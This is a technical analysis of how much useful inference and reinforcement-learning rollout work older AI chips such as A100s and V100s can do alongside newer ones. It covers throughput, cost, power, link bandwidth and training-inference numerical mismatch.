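| H100s, each doing both phases | 6 | $211,000 | 8 ms | not given |
| H100 prefill, A100 decode | 1 + 6 | $151,000 | 162 ms | 91 ms |
| H100 prefill, H100 decode | 1 + 3 | $141,000 | 162 ms | 45 ms |
| A100 prefill, H100 decode | 1 + 3 | $125,000 | 492 ms | 45 ms |

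One chip of either type could handle all the prefill, so the cheaper A100 was the better buy, although it finished only 8 milliseconds under the time limit. Decode needed several chips, and the H100 was the better buy there because it handled 2.5 times as many requests as an A100 for 1.8 times the price.

The result depends on that factor of 2.5. Based on memory bandwidth alone, the factor would be 1.6, which is less than the price ratio. Replacing the six decode A100s would then take four H100s, and the bottom row of the table would cost $160,000, more than the arrangement with A100s on decode. Chen and colleagues calibrated their speeds by hand and did not run the fleets on real hardware. With their constants, a decode step for 128 texts takes 91 milliseconds on an A100 and 45 on an H100. The constants also allow the H100 twice as many 8,192-token texts as the A100, although both chips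 have 80 GB.

Some of the constants seem inconsistent with the hardware. They imply that one A100 can hold KV caches for about a million tokens, which would take about 340 GB for this Llama model in a 16-bit format, far more memory than an A100 has. The comparisons between rows are therefore more useful than the chip count in any one row. The table also omits a fleet that uses only A100s and splits the phases among them. At the same prices and speeds, seven A100s would cost about $136,000 and meet both limits.

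So the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues minimized carbon, with a V100 as the old chip and an A100 as the new one. Chen and colleagues minimized rent, with an A100 as the old chip, and could choose any number of either type. A state that already owns its A100s and cannot buy more H100s wants instead to give the old chips whatever work frees the most H100 time. By the limits above, replacing an hour of H100 decode takes about 1.6 hours on an 80 GB A100, and replacing an hour of H100 prefill takes about 3.2. Decode is therefore the better job for the old chips, unless the measured gap in decode turns out to be much wider than the gap in bandwidth.

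Supporting jobs also have no customer waiting, so they avoid the response-time limits that shape both studies. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, with chats of up to 65,536 tokens, an A100 took between 0.7 and 2.8 seconds to prefill the longest requests. That exceeded the half-second limit, and adding more A100s could not fix it. The same delay would hardly matter for a batch of synthetic data. The study's most relevant result for supporting jobs is probably the simulation of undivided fleets, in which 12 A100s did the work of 6 H100s. That ratio of 0.5 is a little below the 0.61 from bandwidth and well above the 0.32 from arithmetic.

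### Newer chips as the yardstick

Old accelerators look much weaker against chips newer than the H100. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that compares chips on inference by their memory and their links to other chips as well as their arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s.

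The multiples published in the article do not go back as far as the A100, but memory bandwidth gives a rough estimate. The A100 has about 0.42 of the H200's memory bandwidth and little more than half its memory. If the index followed bandwidth alone, a GB300 would equal about 19 A100s. The true ratio could be lower, because in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 delivered only about half the throughput that the index predicted. It could also be higher, because long contexts put accelerators with less memory at a disadvantage.

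The newest generation has also weakened the pattern that lets old chips hold up fairly well at decode. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the total capacity of the world's AI chips for agent work grew nearly twice as much in a year as their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. A few thousand A100s would add noticeably to a hidden program built on H100s but very little to one built on GB300s, so the analyst needs to know which modern chips the program has before converting its old ones into a modern equivalent.

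### Rental prices and electricity

Companies still pay to use A100s, which is some evidence that the chips do useful work. When critics questioned how long AI chips stay valuable, Nvidia pointed to the second-hand market, where older chips move on to inference and scientific computing. Mihir Kshirsagar disputes this defense in *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argues that old chips have too few buyers, that new generations arrive too quickly, and that rents have collapsed. In December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from more than $8, and an A100 rented for about $1.35.

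Kshirsagar takes the small gap between the two prices as a sign that both have fallen to running costs plus a thin margin. The gap could also mean that renters want the chips mostly for decode, since the A100 rented for 64% of the H100's price and has 61% of its bandwidth but only 32% of its arithmetic speed. One pair of prices isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and prices vary widely between sellers. Chen and colleagues cite a March 2026 survey that found A100s below $2.06 an hour at major providers and below $1 on open marketplaces.

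His argument about power is stronger. Each generation does more work per watt, so a data center with a fixed power supply gives up output for every old chip it keeps running. Kshirsagar adds that an old chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. The A100 was far from that point at the rents he reports. It draws up to 400 watts, and even if the rest of the server and the cooling double that, an hour of electricity costs about 8 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a rent of $1.35. The electricity bill is minor, and the scarce resource is the power connection.

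How much energy an older chip wastes depends on the job and on the chip that would replace it. Shi and colleagues list maximum power of 300 watts for the V100 and 400 for the A100, and Chen and colleagues cite measurements of about 600 watts for an H100 under full load. At those figures, the V100 has 3.0 GB/s of memory bandwidth per watt, the 80 GB A100 has 5.1 and the H100 has 5.6. The A100 therefore uses power almost as well as the H100 on decode, but does about half as much work per watt on prefill. Shi and colleagues also found that the V100 and T4 tended to use less energy per token than the A100 on the two small models, but on the largest model only at low request rates.

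Nvidia claims that its GB300 racks, among the newest systems, serve up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200 on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is the vendor's best case, on a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but even a quarter of that gain would make A100s a poor use of limited power for anyone who could buy GB300s.

A state under an agreement may be unable to get newer chips. Its 5,000 A100s would draw about 2 megawatts, or perhaps 4 with servers and cooling. The same power would run about 3,300 H100s, which have only 10% more memory bandwidth in total. If the state can't get newer chips and has a few megawatts to spare, the old ones cost it little to run.

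## Reinforcement-learning rollouts on a separate pool of older chips

The estimates so far are for a model that has finished training. In reinforcement learning, the weights change every few minutes, so a rollout chip also has to receive each new version and return its attempts before they are out of date.

### One turn of the loop

Reinforcement learning with a separate rollout pool repeats five steps:

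1. The trainer sends its current weights to the rollout pool.
2. The rollout chips generate several attempts at each prompt in a batch. In a coding task, the model may write a program, run it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), read the error messages and try again.
3. A program scores each attempt, for example by the share of tests that the code passes.
4. The pool returns the attempts to the trainer, with their scores and the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote it.
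5. The trainer changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that most open-weight models train with some variant of GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same prompt. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. If two of eight attempts solve a problem, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the work of the chips that generated the group is wasted.

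The advantage then enters a formula for the update. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HetRL*, give the version for PPO, an older method. The trainer tries to maximize the average, over all tokens, of

min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*) × *A*)

*A* is the advantage, and *r* is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function holds *r* within a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the model wrote a token with probability 0.50 in an attempt that succeeded. Training raises that probability to 0.60, where the clipped term stops pushing it higher. If other updates have already raised it to 0.65 by the time the attempt arrives, the token contributes nothing. The trainer therefore learns most from attempts by a model close to its current one.

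PPO runs three more models over each finished attempt: one to score it, one to predict the score, and a frozen copy of the original model to measure how far the trained model has drifted. These models process text without generating any, so the work resembles prefill, where older chips are weaker. GRPO drops the model that predicts the score.

### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for a full batch of attempts, and the rollout chips then wait for the new weights. If generation takes ten minutes and the update takes two, a separate rollout pool is idle for a sixth of the time and the trainer for five sixths. This would be a poor use of old chips, because the H100s they were supposed to free would be idle most of the time.

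In asynchronous training, the rollout chips generate the next batch while the trainer is still working on the previous one, so some attempts come from an older version of the model. An attempt's staleness is the number of weight updates between the version that produced it and the version the trainer is updating when it uses the attempt.

Rollout chips can finish the attempts in progress before loading new weights, but then one very long attempt keeps a chip on old weights. Alternatively, they can load the new weights in the middle of an attempt, in which case different versions of the model write different parts of it.

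The second method can be slow on old chips. The KV cache comes from the old weights, so a system called AReaL recomputes it with the new ones, which is prefill work. If two 80 GB A100s run the 32-billion-weight model from the previous section, with 45 attempts in progress of 4,000 tokens each, recomputing the caches at half of peak speed takes about 38 seconds after every update, compared with 12 seconds on two H100s. Another system, PipelineRL, avoids this delay by keeping the old cache.

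Some staleness is harmless, but Chen, Cheang and Patel write that samples that are too stale degrade learning, so developers set a staleness budget, the maximum age at which the trainer accepts an attempt. Two of their own runs allowed 16 updates. The budget also limits how far the two pools can differ in speed. If the rollout pool is too fast, finished attempts queue up and age, and if it is too slow, the trainer runs out of attempts and idles.

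Slower chips add little staleness to attempts of ordinary length. The same two A100s, fully loaded, need at least 5.2 minutes to generate 8,000 tokens for each attempt, and two H100s need 3.2 minutes. If the trainer updates the weights every four minutes, most attempts are one or two updates old in both cases.

### CadenceRL: three kinds of chip in three clusters

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese developer StepFun and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, tested a rollout pool of this kind in September 2026. Their system, CadenceRL, did all its training on Nvidia H800s and ran rollouts on a mix of H800s and two Chinese chips, Huawei's A910X and Iluvatar's BI-V150. Each kind of chip had its own cluster. A dedicated link of 20 gigabits a second (Gbps) joined the clusters, while each cluster's internal network had eight 200 Gbps links.

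The two Chinese chips look a lot like older Nvidia ones on paper:

| | Huawei A910X | A100 (80 GB) | Iluvatar BI-V150 | V100 (32 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 313 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS | 96 TFLOPS | 125 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 64 GB | 80 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,935 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

This is an analogy, not a test of the A100 or V100. The chips have different designs and run different software, and the V100 would also need the model weights converted to FP16.

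In the experiments, the specifications in the table didn't always predict which chip was faster. With the same number of texts on each chip, the BI-V150 generated short texts faster than the A910X, although it has less than a third of the arithmetic speed and 41% of the bandwidth. The gap narrowed as the texts grew. In complete runs, the pool of 32 A910Xs did better than the pool of 32 BI-V150s, as their specifications suggest. Li and colleagues ran the model on pairs of chips, and a pair of A910Xs can work on more texts at once because it has 128 GB of memory, against 64 GB for a pair of BI-V150s.

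In any rollout pool, a chip works efficiently at first, while it has many short texts. As these finish, it is left with a few long ones, its output falls, and it cannot load the next weights until the last text is done. CadenceRL's scheduler addresses this in two stages. While new prompts are available, it removes the longest text from a chip whose memory is filling up and adds shorter ones. When the staleness budget allows no more new prompts, it moves the remaining long texts to the chips that handle them best, which frees the weaker chips for the next version of the model.

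The H800s therefore handled the longest texts, and the cheaper chips kept large batches of short ones. The clusters sent texts to each other as tokens, and the receiving chip rebuilt the cache. For the 32-billion-weight example model, an 8,000-token text takes about 32 KB as tokens and 2.1 GB as a cache.

The test used a batch of 8,192 attempts, 16 for each of 512 prompts in mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Some tasks allowed up to 12 calls to outside tools. On mixed pools, CadenceRL generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the strongest competing scheduler. It also cut tail latency, the time within which 95% of attempts finished, by up to 64%.

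These percentages compare schedulers on the same chips, so they don't measure what the older-style chips added. Li and colleagues also tested only small models, Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, and ran only the smallest on mixed pools, which had at most 40 chips. On H800s alone, CadenceRL roughly matched its competitors' output with the smallest model and fell behind them with the larger two, partly because moving caches adds more overhead as models grow. The gain on mixed pools may shrink with larger models for the same reason.

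In the pool of 32 BI-V150s, one in twenty long attempts spent at least 81% of its duration paused, waiting for a chip with free memory. In the pool of 32 A910Xs, one in twenty spent at least 40% of its duration this way. The V100 has the same 32 GB of memory as the BI-V150, so a pool of V100s would probably have similar delays.

In a test with the largest model, raising the staleness budget from one update to three increased output, but raising it further reduced output. Tail latency rose with every increase in the budget.

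The average score, a measure of training quality, rose at nearly the same rate under all six schedulers over 30 updates. This is reassuring, but the test was a short run on one small model with a staleness budget of one update. It also included a scheduler that Li and colleagues left out of the mixed-pool tests because it assumes identical chips, so the curves may come from a pool of H800s alone.

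### AReaL-Hex: fast memory and slow arithmetic

Ten months earlier, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL-HEX*, had tried a mixture of two Nvidia chips and kept the budget fixed. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export limits, has little arithmetic speed and a lot of memory bandwidth. The H800 is the reverse. The rents were $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, so three clusters cost roughly the same:

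| Cluster | Rent per hour |
|---|---|
| 32 H800s | $169 |
| 88 H20s | $163 |
| 24 H800s and 24 H20s | $171 |

The mixed cluster used H20s to generate attempts at mathematics problems and H800s to train. With models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, it finished the same work 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the single-type clusters. In a second round of experiments, it was 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone.

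In the comparison closest to the analyst's question, Yan and colleagues looked for a mixed cluster that would match rather than beat 24 H800s, and found one that cost $86.64 an hour instead of $126.72. At the stated rents, a 32-chip cluster at that price must have had 8 H800s and 24 H20s. Its output was within about 6% of the H800 cluster's for all three models. The 24 H20s therefore replaced 16 H800s, which count as freed compute in this reference.

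An A100 would probably free less than an H20. The H20 has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, nearly twice that of an 80 GB A100 and more than that of an H100. The A100 and V100 are slower than the H100 in both memory bandwidth and arithmetic.

The cost figures also show that bandwidth can overpredict speed. Generating a token cost 2.72 times less on an H20 than on an H800, while the H20's rent was 2.85 times lower. If the costs are simply rent divided by speed, one H20 generated about 95% as many tokens per hour as one H800. Yet Yan and colleagues list their H800s at 2,000 GB/s, half the H20's figure. Those H800s may have been faster than listed, since Li and colleagues give 3,350 GB/s for a chip of the same name, but even then bandwidth would put the H20 about a fifth ahead. The H20's advantage in this test came from its lower rent. An A100's bandwidth implies 0.61 of an H100's speed, which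 is better treated as a ceiling than as an expected value.

### Tests that include A100s

HetRL (He et al., ETH Zurich and Amazon Web Services) is the most useful published test that includes A100s. It used 24 A100s with 40 GB of memory each, 24 L40S chips and 16 L4s. The L40S and L4 are Nvidia chips with slower memory than the A100, though the L40S is slightly faster at arithmetic. HetRL's scheduler searched for the best way to divide the reinforcement-learning work among these chips and the links between them.

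When all the chips were in one region, adding the 40 other chips to the 24 A100s made training 1.57 to 2.0 times as fast. Based on the chips' specifications, the addition increased the pool's memory bandwidth by about 50% and its arithmetic speed by about 140%, so the gain in training speed fell between the two.

He and colleagues also imitated clusters in different places by slowing the network to the speeds they had measured between cities in Europe and the United States, with links as slow as 0.9 Gbps. Separation removed much of the benefit, but chips spread over several places still trained 1.09 to 1.77 times as fast as 24 A100s in one place. The headline figure, up to 9.17 times the speed of existing systems, comes from comparisons with software built for identical chips on fast networks, so it is weak evidence about the chips themselves.

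The test has limits that matter here, some of which He and colleagues state themselves:

- The A100 was the chip with the fastest memory in the pool, and there were no H100s. The test shows that A100s can do this work but not how many modern chips they would free.
- The models had 4 to 14 billion weights, and prompts and answers could each have at most 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models write far more.
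- All three chips were Nvidia's, on Amazon's own networking software.
- HetRL plans the division of work in advance. It can make a new plan when it saves a checkpoint, but it cannot adapt in the middle of a step when the network changes.
- The check on training quality used one model of 1.7 billion weights and two sets of mathematics problems. Mixed chips reached about the same accuracy as identical ones, and the study leaves a fuller examination of numerical disagreement between chips to later work.

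Two smaller cases show that A100-generation chips can run the whole reinforcement-learning loop at small scale. *CTRL* (2026) includes experiments on a machine with four A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia sold in China, but the same four chips generate attempts and train, so there is no separate pool. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes training a search agent with 4 billion weights on eight 40 GB A100s. Later work in that account, with 14-billion-weight and mixture-of-experts models, ran on eight H100s.

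*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that an H100 is about 1.7 times as fast as an A100 at generation alone. This agrees with the ratio of their bandwidths, but it is an estimate from specifications, not a new measurement.

### What has to cross the link

A separate pool may be in another building or city, so the analyst needs to know how much data the loop moves in each direction. The two amounts are very different.

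The trainer sends the rollout pool a full copy of the weights. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 671 GB in an 8-bit format, or 5,368 gigabits. Sending it at 20 Gbps takes 268 seconds, or about 4.5 minutes.

The pool sends back the generated tokens and their probabilities. A batch of 8,192 attempts of 8,000 tokens each has about 65.5 million tokens. At four bytes for each token and four for its probability, the batch is 524 MB and crosses the same link in a fifth of a second. The weights are nearly 1,300 times larger than the batch.

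These times assume a fully used link, and real transfers take much longer. Yan and colleagues measured weight updates between H800s and H20s over a link of 1.5 gigabytes a second. The model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 GB in a 16-bit format, so its transfer should have taken 19 seconds, but it took 113. Updates for the other two models were also five to six times slower than calculated. On average, updates took 13.5% of the running time, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone. According to He and colleagues, their own weight updates, which use code from an existing open-source system, may be 100 times slower than the theoretical best. They add that newer software narrows the gap by sending data directly between individual chips.

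| Model | Size of weights | 20 Gbps, fully used | 20 Gbps, six times slower | 1 Gbps, fully used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, 16-bit | 64 GB | 26 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 235 billion weights, 8-bit | 235 GB | 94 seconds | 9.4 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 671 billion weights, 8-bit | 671 GB | 4.5 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.5 hours |

These transfer times matter more when the weights change often. At the ceiling speeds from the previous section, 100 A100s would need about 19 minutes to generate the batch of 8,192 attempts with the smallest model in the table, so a 26-second transfer hardly matters. The same batch would take 100 V100s about 52 minutes.

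Larger models leave less time between weight transfers. In one SemiAnalysis run, the rollout pool delivered 1.95 attempts a second for a batch of 512, or one weight update about every 4.4 minutes. At that pace, a 671 GB model would keep a 20 Gbps link permanently busy, and the pool would always be at least one update behind. If the transfer took 27 minutes, the trainer would make about six more updates before each copy arrived. A budget of 16 updates could cover that delay, though long attempts would add to it. The trainer can also send out weights less often, as in another SemiAnalysis run, where it sent them only every fifth update.

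The table assumes that each site receives one copy and spreads it over its own fast network. If ten groups of chips each fetched their own copy through the same link, each transfer in the table would take ten times as long.

### Very large models, long tasks and slow finishers

No published test appears to cover rollouts on V100s or A100s for a model with several hundred billion weights. The closest evidence at that size comes from modern chips. Chen, Cheang and Patel ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks with two large open models, Qwen3 (235 billion weights) and Z.ai's GLM-5.

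| Model | Trainer | Rollout pool | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking version | 64 H200s | 192 chips | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 128 H200s | 128 H200s | 74% |
| Qwen3, standard version | 32 to 48 GB300s | 24 GB300s | 30–60% |
| Qwen3, thinking version, other software | 32 H200s | 64 H200s | 60% |

Every trainer ran short of attempts, which suggests that a large program would benefit from extra rollout chips, even slow ones. But in the GLM-5 run, the tasks were too easy. On average, every attempt succeeded on 55% of the problems. Those groups of attempts had no training value, and a larger pool would have produced more of them. In the third run, sandboxes were the bottleneck once simultaneous attempts reached 960. Some took an hour to start because the account had hit its limits. Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, so older accelerators would not relieve the shortage.

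The first difficulty with old chips is fitting the model in memory. The 235-billion-weight model takes 235 GB in an 8-bit format, which leaves 405 GB for caches in a server of eight 80 GB A100s. A server of eight 32 GB V100s would have only 21 GB left, so the model would have to span two servers. GLM-5 ran on groups of 32 H200s, with the model's experts split among the chips. Experts are the blocks of weights that a mixture-of-experts model selects from for each token. The chips in such a group exchange data constantly. Matching the group's memory would take about 56 of the 80 GB A100s, in seven servers, or 141 V100s, in 18. A smaller group might hold the model and run it less efficiently, but in either case the old servers would need fast links to each other. Each group can still produce rollouts independently of the others, but larger models need larger groups.

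Long agent tasks put pressure on memory. In the third run, 3–8% of the attempts reached the limit of 128,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-weight example model, one text of that length has a cache of about 34 GB by the end. The table gives the best possible times for writing such texts from the start:

| | Texts at once | Time | Output per chip, as a share of an H100's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four V100s (32 GB) | 1 | 48 minutes | 0.16 |
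| Two A100s (80 GB) | 2 | 51 minutes | 0.61 |
| Two H100s | 2 | 31 minutes | 1 |

The A100 stays at 0.61, but the V100 drops well below the 0.27 that its bandwidth would allow, because a second text does not quite fit.

Tool use puts both older chips at a further disadvantage. Over the GLM-5 run, the number of tool calls and the length of the replies both grew, and the work shifted toward prefill because the model has to process the output of every tool. The operators kept the caches of paused attempts in the servers' ordinary memory, a terabyte per server. A chip without access to the saved cache has to process the whole text again, and an A100 does that at about a third of an H100's speed.

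An interrupted agent task can also go stale in a way that counting weight updates doesn't measure. If the trainer changes the weights while an attempt is paused, the newer model resumes in a sandbox with half-finished edits that an older version made. Chen, Cheang and Patel suspect that this lowered the success rate in the fourth run. This mismatch can happen more often when a chip's small memory forces it to pause attempts more often.

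A small share of slow chips can delay a much larger share of a batch. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a group isn't complete until its slowest attempt finishes. If a scheduler sends 10% of attempts to old chips at random and each group has 16 attempts, about 81% of groups (1 − 0.9^16) would include at least one attempt on an old chip. Attempts can also be slow on new hardware. One attempt in the third run took 7,500 seconds, about two hours, on some of Nvidia's newest chips.

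Developers often respond by starting more attempts than they need and discarding the unfinished ones once the batch is full. In the first run, the pool discarded 60% of the attempts it started. If A100s and H100s began the same mix of tasks together, the A100s would finish later and have more of their work discarded. They would then contribute less than their speed suggests, possibly much less. Keeping each group on one kind of chip would avoid mixing fast and slow attempts, but the groups on old chips would still finish late. CadenceRL moves long texts to the fastest chips once it is clear that they are long, which requires keeping some modern chips in the rollout pool.

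## Numerical differences between rollout chips and training chips

The rollout pool returns each attempt with the probability that the model gave each token. The trainer compares these probabilities with its own to see how much the model has changed since the attempt was generated. However, two chips with identical weights also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. This training-inference mismatch remains even when every attempt was generated with the current weights, and older chips add more possible causes.

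### Where the differences come from

Chips round the result of every operation, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

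The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) names two sources of mismatch. Inference programs such as vLLM use fast kernels that training programs can't use, and even the same kernel may divide up its sums differently when the batch size changes. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that inference programs produce tokens one at a time, while the trainer processes the finished text all at once.

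Using older chips for rollouts adds to these differences. The slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* explain that kernels differ between GPU types, and that splitting a model over a different number of chips also changes the output. The 32-billion-weight model from earlier sections fits on two H100s but needs four V100s, so a V100 rollout pool would differ from an H100 trainer in both respects.

Rounding differences are a larger problem for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, because a tiny difference can change which experts the model selects for a token, and that changes everything calculated afterwards. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between training and inference for both kinds of model in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In the dense model, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. In the mixture-of-experts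 model, most were also small, but a few were very large, and these grew as the training and inference programs picked different experts in more layers.

### Why reinforcement learning is more sensitive

These differences hardly matter for ordinary inference, because slightly different probabilities usually lead to an answer of about the same quality. Qi and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on problems from the AMC, an American maths competition, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The model scored 62.4% in BF16, 63.1% in FP16 and 62.4% in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format.

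In reinforcement learning, the trainer works out how to change its own version of the model from text that a slightly different version wrote. The mismatch ratio measures the difference for one token:

mismatch ratio = training probability ÷ rollout probability

Both probabilities come from the same weights, so staleness affects only the PPO ratio *r* from the previous section. If the weights have changed since the attempt, the trainer also has to multiply by *r*, and it calculates both probabilities in *r*.

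Suppose a rollout chip gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, and the trainer gives them 0.51, 0.78 and 0.91. The ratios are 1.020, 0.975 and 1.011. The ratio for the whole answer is their product, about 1.006, because the errors nearly cancel. They cancel less completely over thousands of tokens, and not at all if they all point the same way:

| Error in each token's ratio | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
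|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, in random directions | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.2 |
| 1%, in random directions | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.1%, always upward | 2.7 | 3,000 | 78 trillion |

The first two rows show a typical ratio for the whole answer, which could equally be one divided by that number.

Uncertain tokens cause most of the trouble. Yu and colleagues show that

mismatch ratio = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the training probability and *d* is the token's odds in training divided by its odds in the rollout. If the odds differ by 10%, so that *d* is 1.1, a token with probability 0.5 has a ratio of 1.05, but a token with probability 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.001. This may explain why agent tasks collapse so often. As Lu (2025), in *LLM-RL Training Stability*, points out, text returned by outside tools is often unlike the model's training data, so the model writes more low-probability tokens after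 reading it.

The errors can then compound, because a distorted update changes the weights and the new weights produce the next batch of attempts. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before every collapse in their tests, sometimes until one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

### The ByteDance runs

Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance described such collapses in *When Speed Kills Stability* (2025). They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights to solve problems with outside tools, on a cluster of L20s, Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. Each step used 1,024 attempts, 16 for each of 64 prompts. All four runs improved for a while, then collapsed as their gradients suddenly became enormous. The usual fixes did not help, and the runs that used each batch for only one update failed too.

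Lu's summary of this and related work reports how the mismatch varied between chips. The measure is the average, over the tokens in the rollouts, of the natural logarithm of rollout probability divided by training probability. Multiplying it by the length of an answer shows how much less likely the trainer considers the whole answer:

| Chip | Average mismatch per token | Typical gap over 8,000 tokens |
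|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 | 55 to 3,000 times |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 to 10^35 times |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 | 10^35 times or more |

Lu adds that a run of the same code could collapse on L20s and recover immediately when restarted from a checkpoint on H20s. Judged by this table alone, A100s would be nearly useless for long rollouts.

There are several reasons to doubt that. Liu and colleagues have revised their post, correcting some readings of figures and limiting its claims to the runs that support them, so the ranges Lu took from the original may no longer hold. The chip names also differ, as the slides cite the same post for the stability of the H200, not the H20. The comparison also seems to be between whole jobs that each ran on one kind of chip, which differs from using A100s for rollouts and H100s for training.

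Software probably accounts for much of the A100's mismatch. Lu reports that turning off cascade attention, a vLLM feature that reuses calculations when several requests begin with the same text, greatly reduces the mismatch on A100s. Rollouts use this feature constantly because they make many attempts at each prompt.

### VeXact: collapse on identical chips

The ByteDance runs could have failed for several reasons at once. VeXact, a rollout program, removes this ambiguity by matching the trainer's probabilities to the last bit. To do this, it uses the same kernels as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order. Its developers compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical training runs on mathematics problems.

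The first test trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on 64 H100s, using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that uses each batch for one update. With vLLM, the average training score rose to 0.574, then fell after step 280 and eventually reached 0.255. The score on a separate set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training score reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534, and the run was still improving.

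The second test used GRPO with a dense model of 1.7 billion weights on eight H100s. GRPO needs the old probability of each token, which the trainer can either recalculate or take from the rollout program:

| Source of the old probability | Training score |
|---|---|
| VeXact, where both are identical | stayed around 0.93 |
| Recalculated by the trainer | fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665 |
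| Taken from vLLM | fell to about 0.4 |

Recalculating the token probabilities fails because the trainer then measures its changes from a model that did not write the text. Using vLLM's probabilities corrects this, but the trainer still improves its own version of the model, and the improvement may not carry over to vLLM. In an early test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

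Every chip in these tests was an H100, so an all-H100 program has this problem too. The collapses took hundreds of steps to appear, so CadenceRL's test of 30 updates was too short to rule out a collapse on a mixed pool. The VeXact study also found that a standard warning measure stayed flat for the first 700 steps of the recalculated run, because it compared the trainer's old and new probabilities. To see the problem early, an operator has to compare rollout probabilities directly with training probabilities.

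### Weighting and discarding attempts

Importance sampling corrects the update by multiplying each token's contribution by its mismatch ratio, or an answer's contribution by the ratio for the whole answer. This is correct on average, but a few huge ratios can dominate a batch. Yu and colleagues calculated that for their trained mixture-of-experts model, the theoretical limit on the error was more than 20 times higher with the exact correction than with none. Li and Liu (2025) show that when the correction is applied to whole answers, its variance can grow exponentially with the answer's length.

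Developers therefore limit the ratios. Truncation caps any ratio above a threshold, and masking discards the token or the whole answer. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncation stabilizes training even when the rollouts use much lower precision. Qi and colleagues had less success. They used eight 80 GB A100s and 1,460 problems that their model of 1.5 billion weights could already solve 20–80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%. They tested two training frameworks, and the first two rows give a figure for each:

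| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO, token ratios capped | BF16 | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO, whole answers masked | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Simple importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | stable |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single bad token makes the whole answer unreliable, so the trainer should discard all of it. In their example, the rollout program gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the trainer gives it 0.001, after a change of experts. They put the ratio at about 900, but they define it as the trainer's probability divided by the rollout program's, which gives about 1/900. Their method stabilized the training of a model with 8 billion weights. The theoretical guarantee is weak, because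 for an answer of 4,096 tokens it limits the error in predicting the next update's effect only to about 4, when the highest possible reward is 1.

Discarding whole answers removes long ones more often. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, the trainer discards about 1% of answers with 1,000 tokens and 27% of answers with 32,000. The method can also strain the link between the two pools, because its exact version needs the rollout probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For the batch of 8,192 attempts from the previous section and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, these probabilities take up about 20 TB in a 16-bit format, which would take 2.2 hours to send over a 20 Gbps link. A separate pool would have to use the approximate version, which needs only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote.

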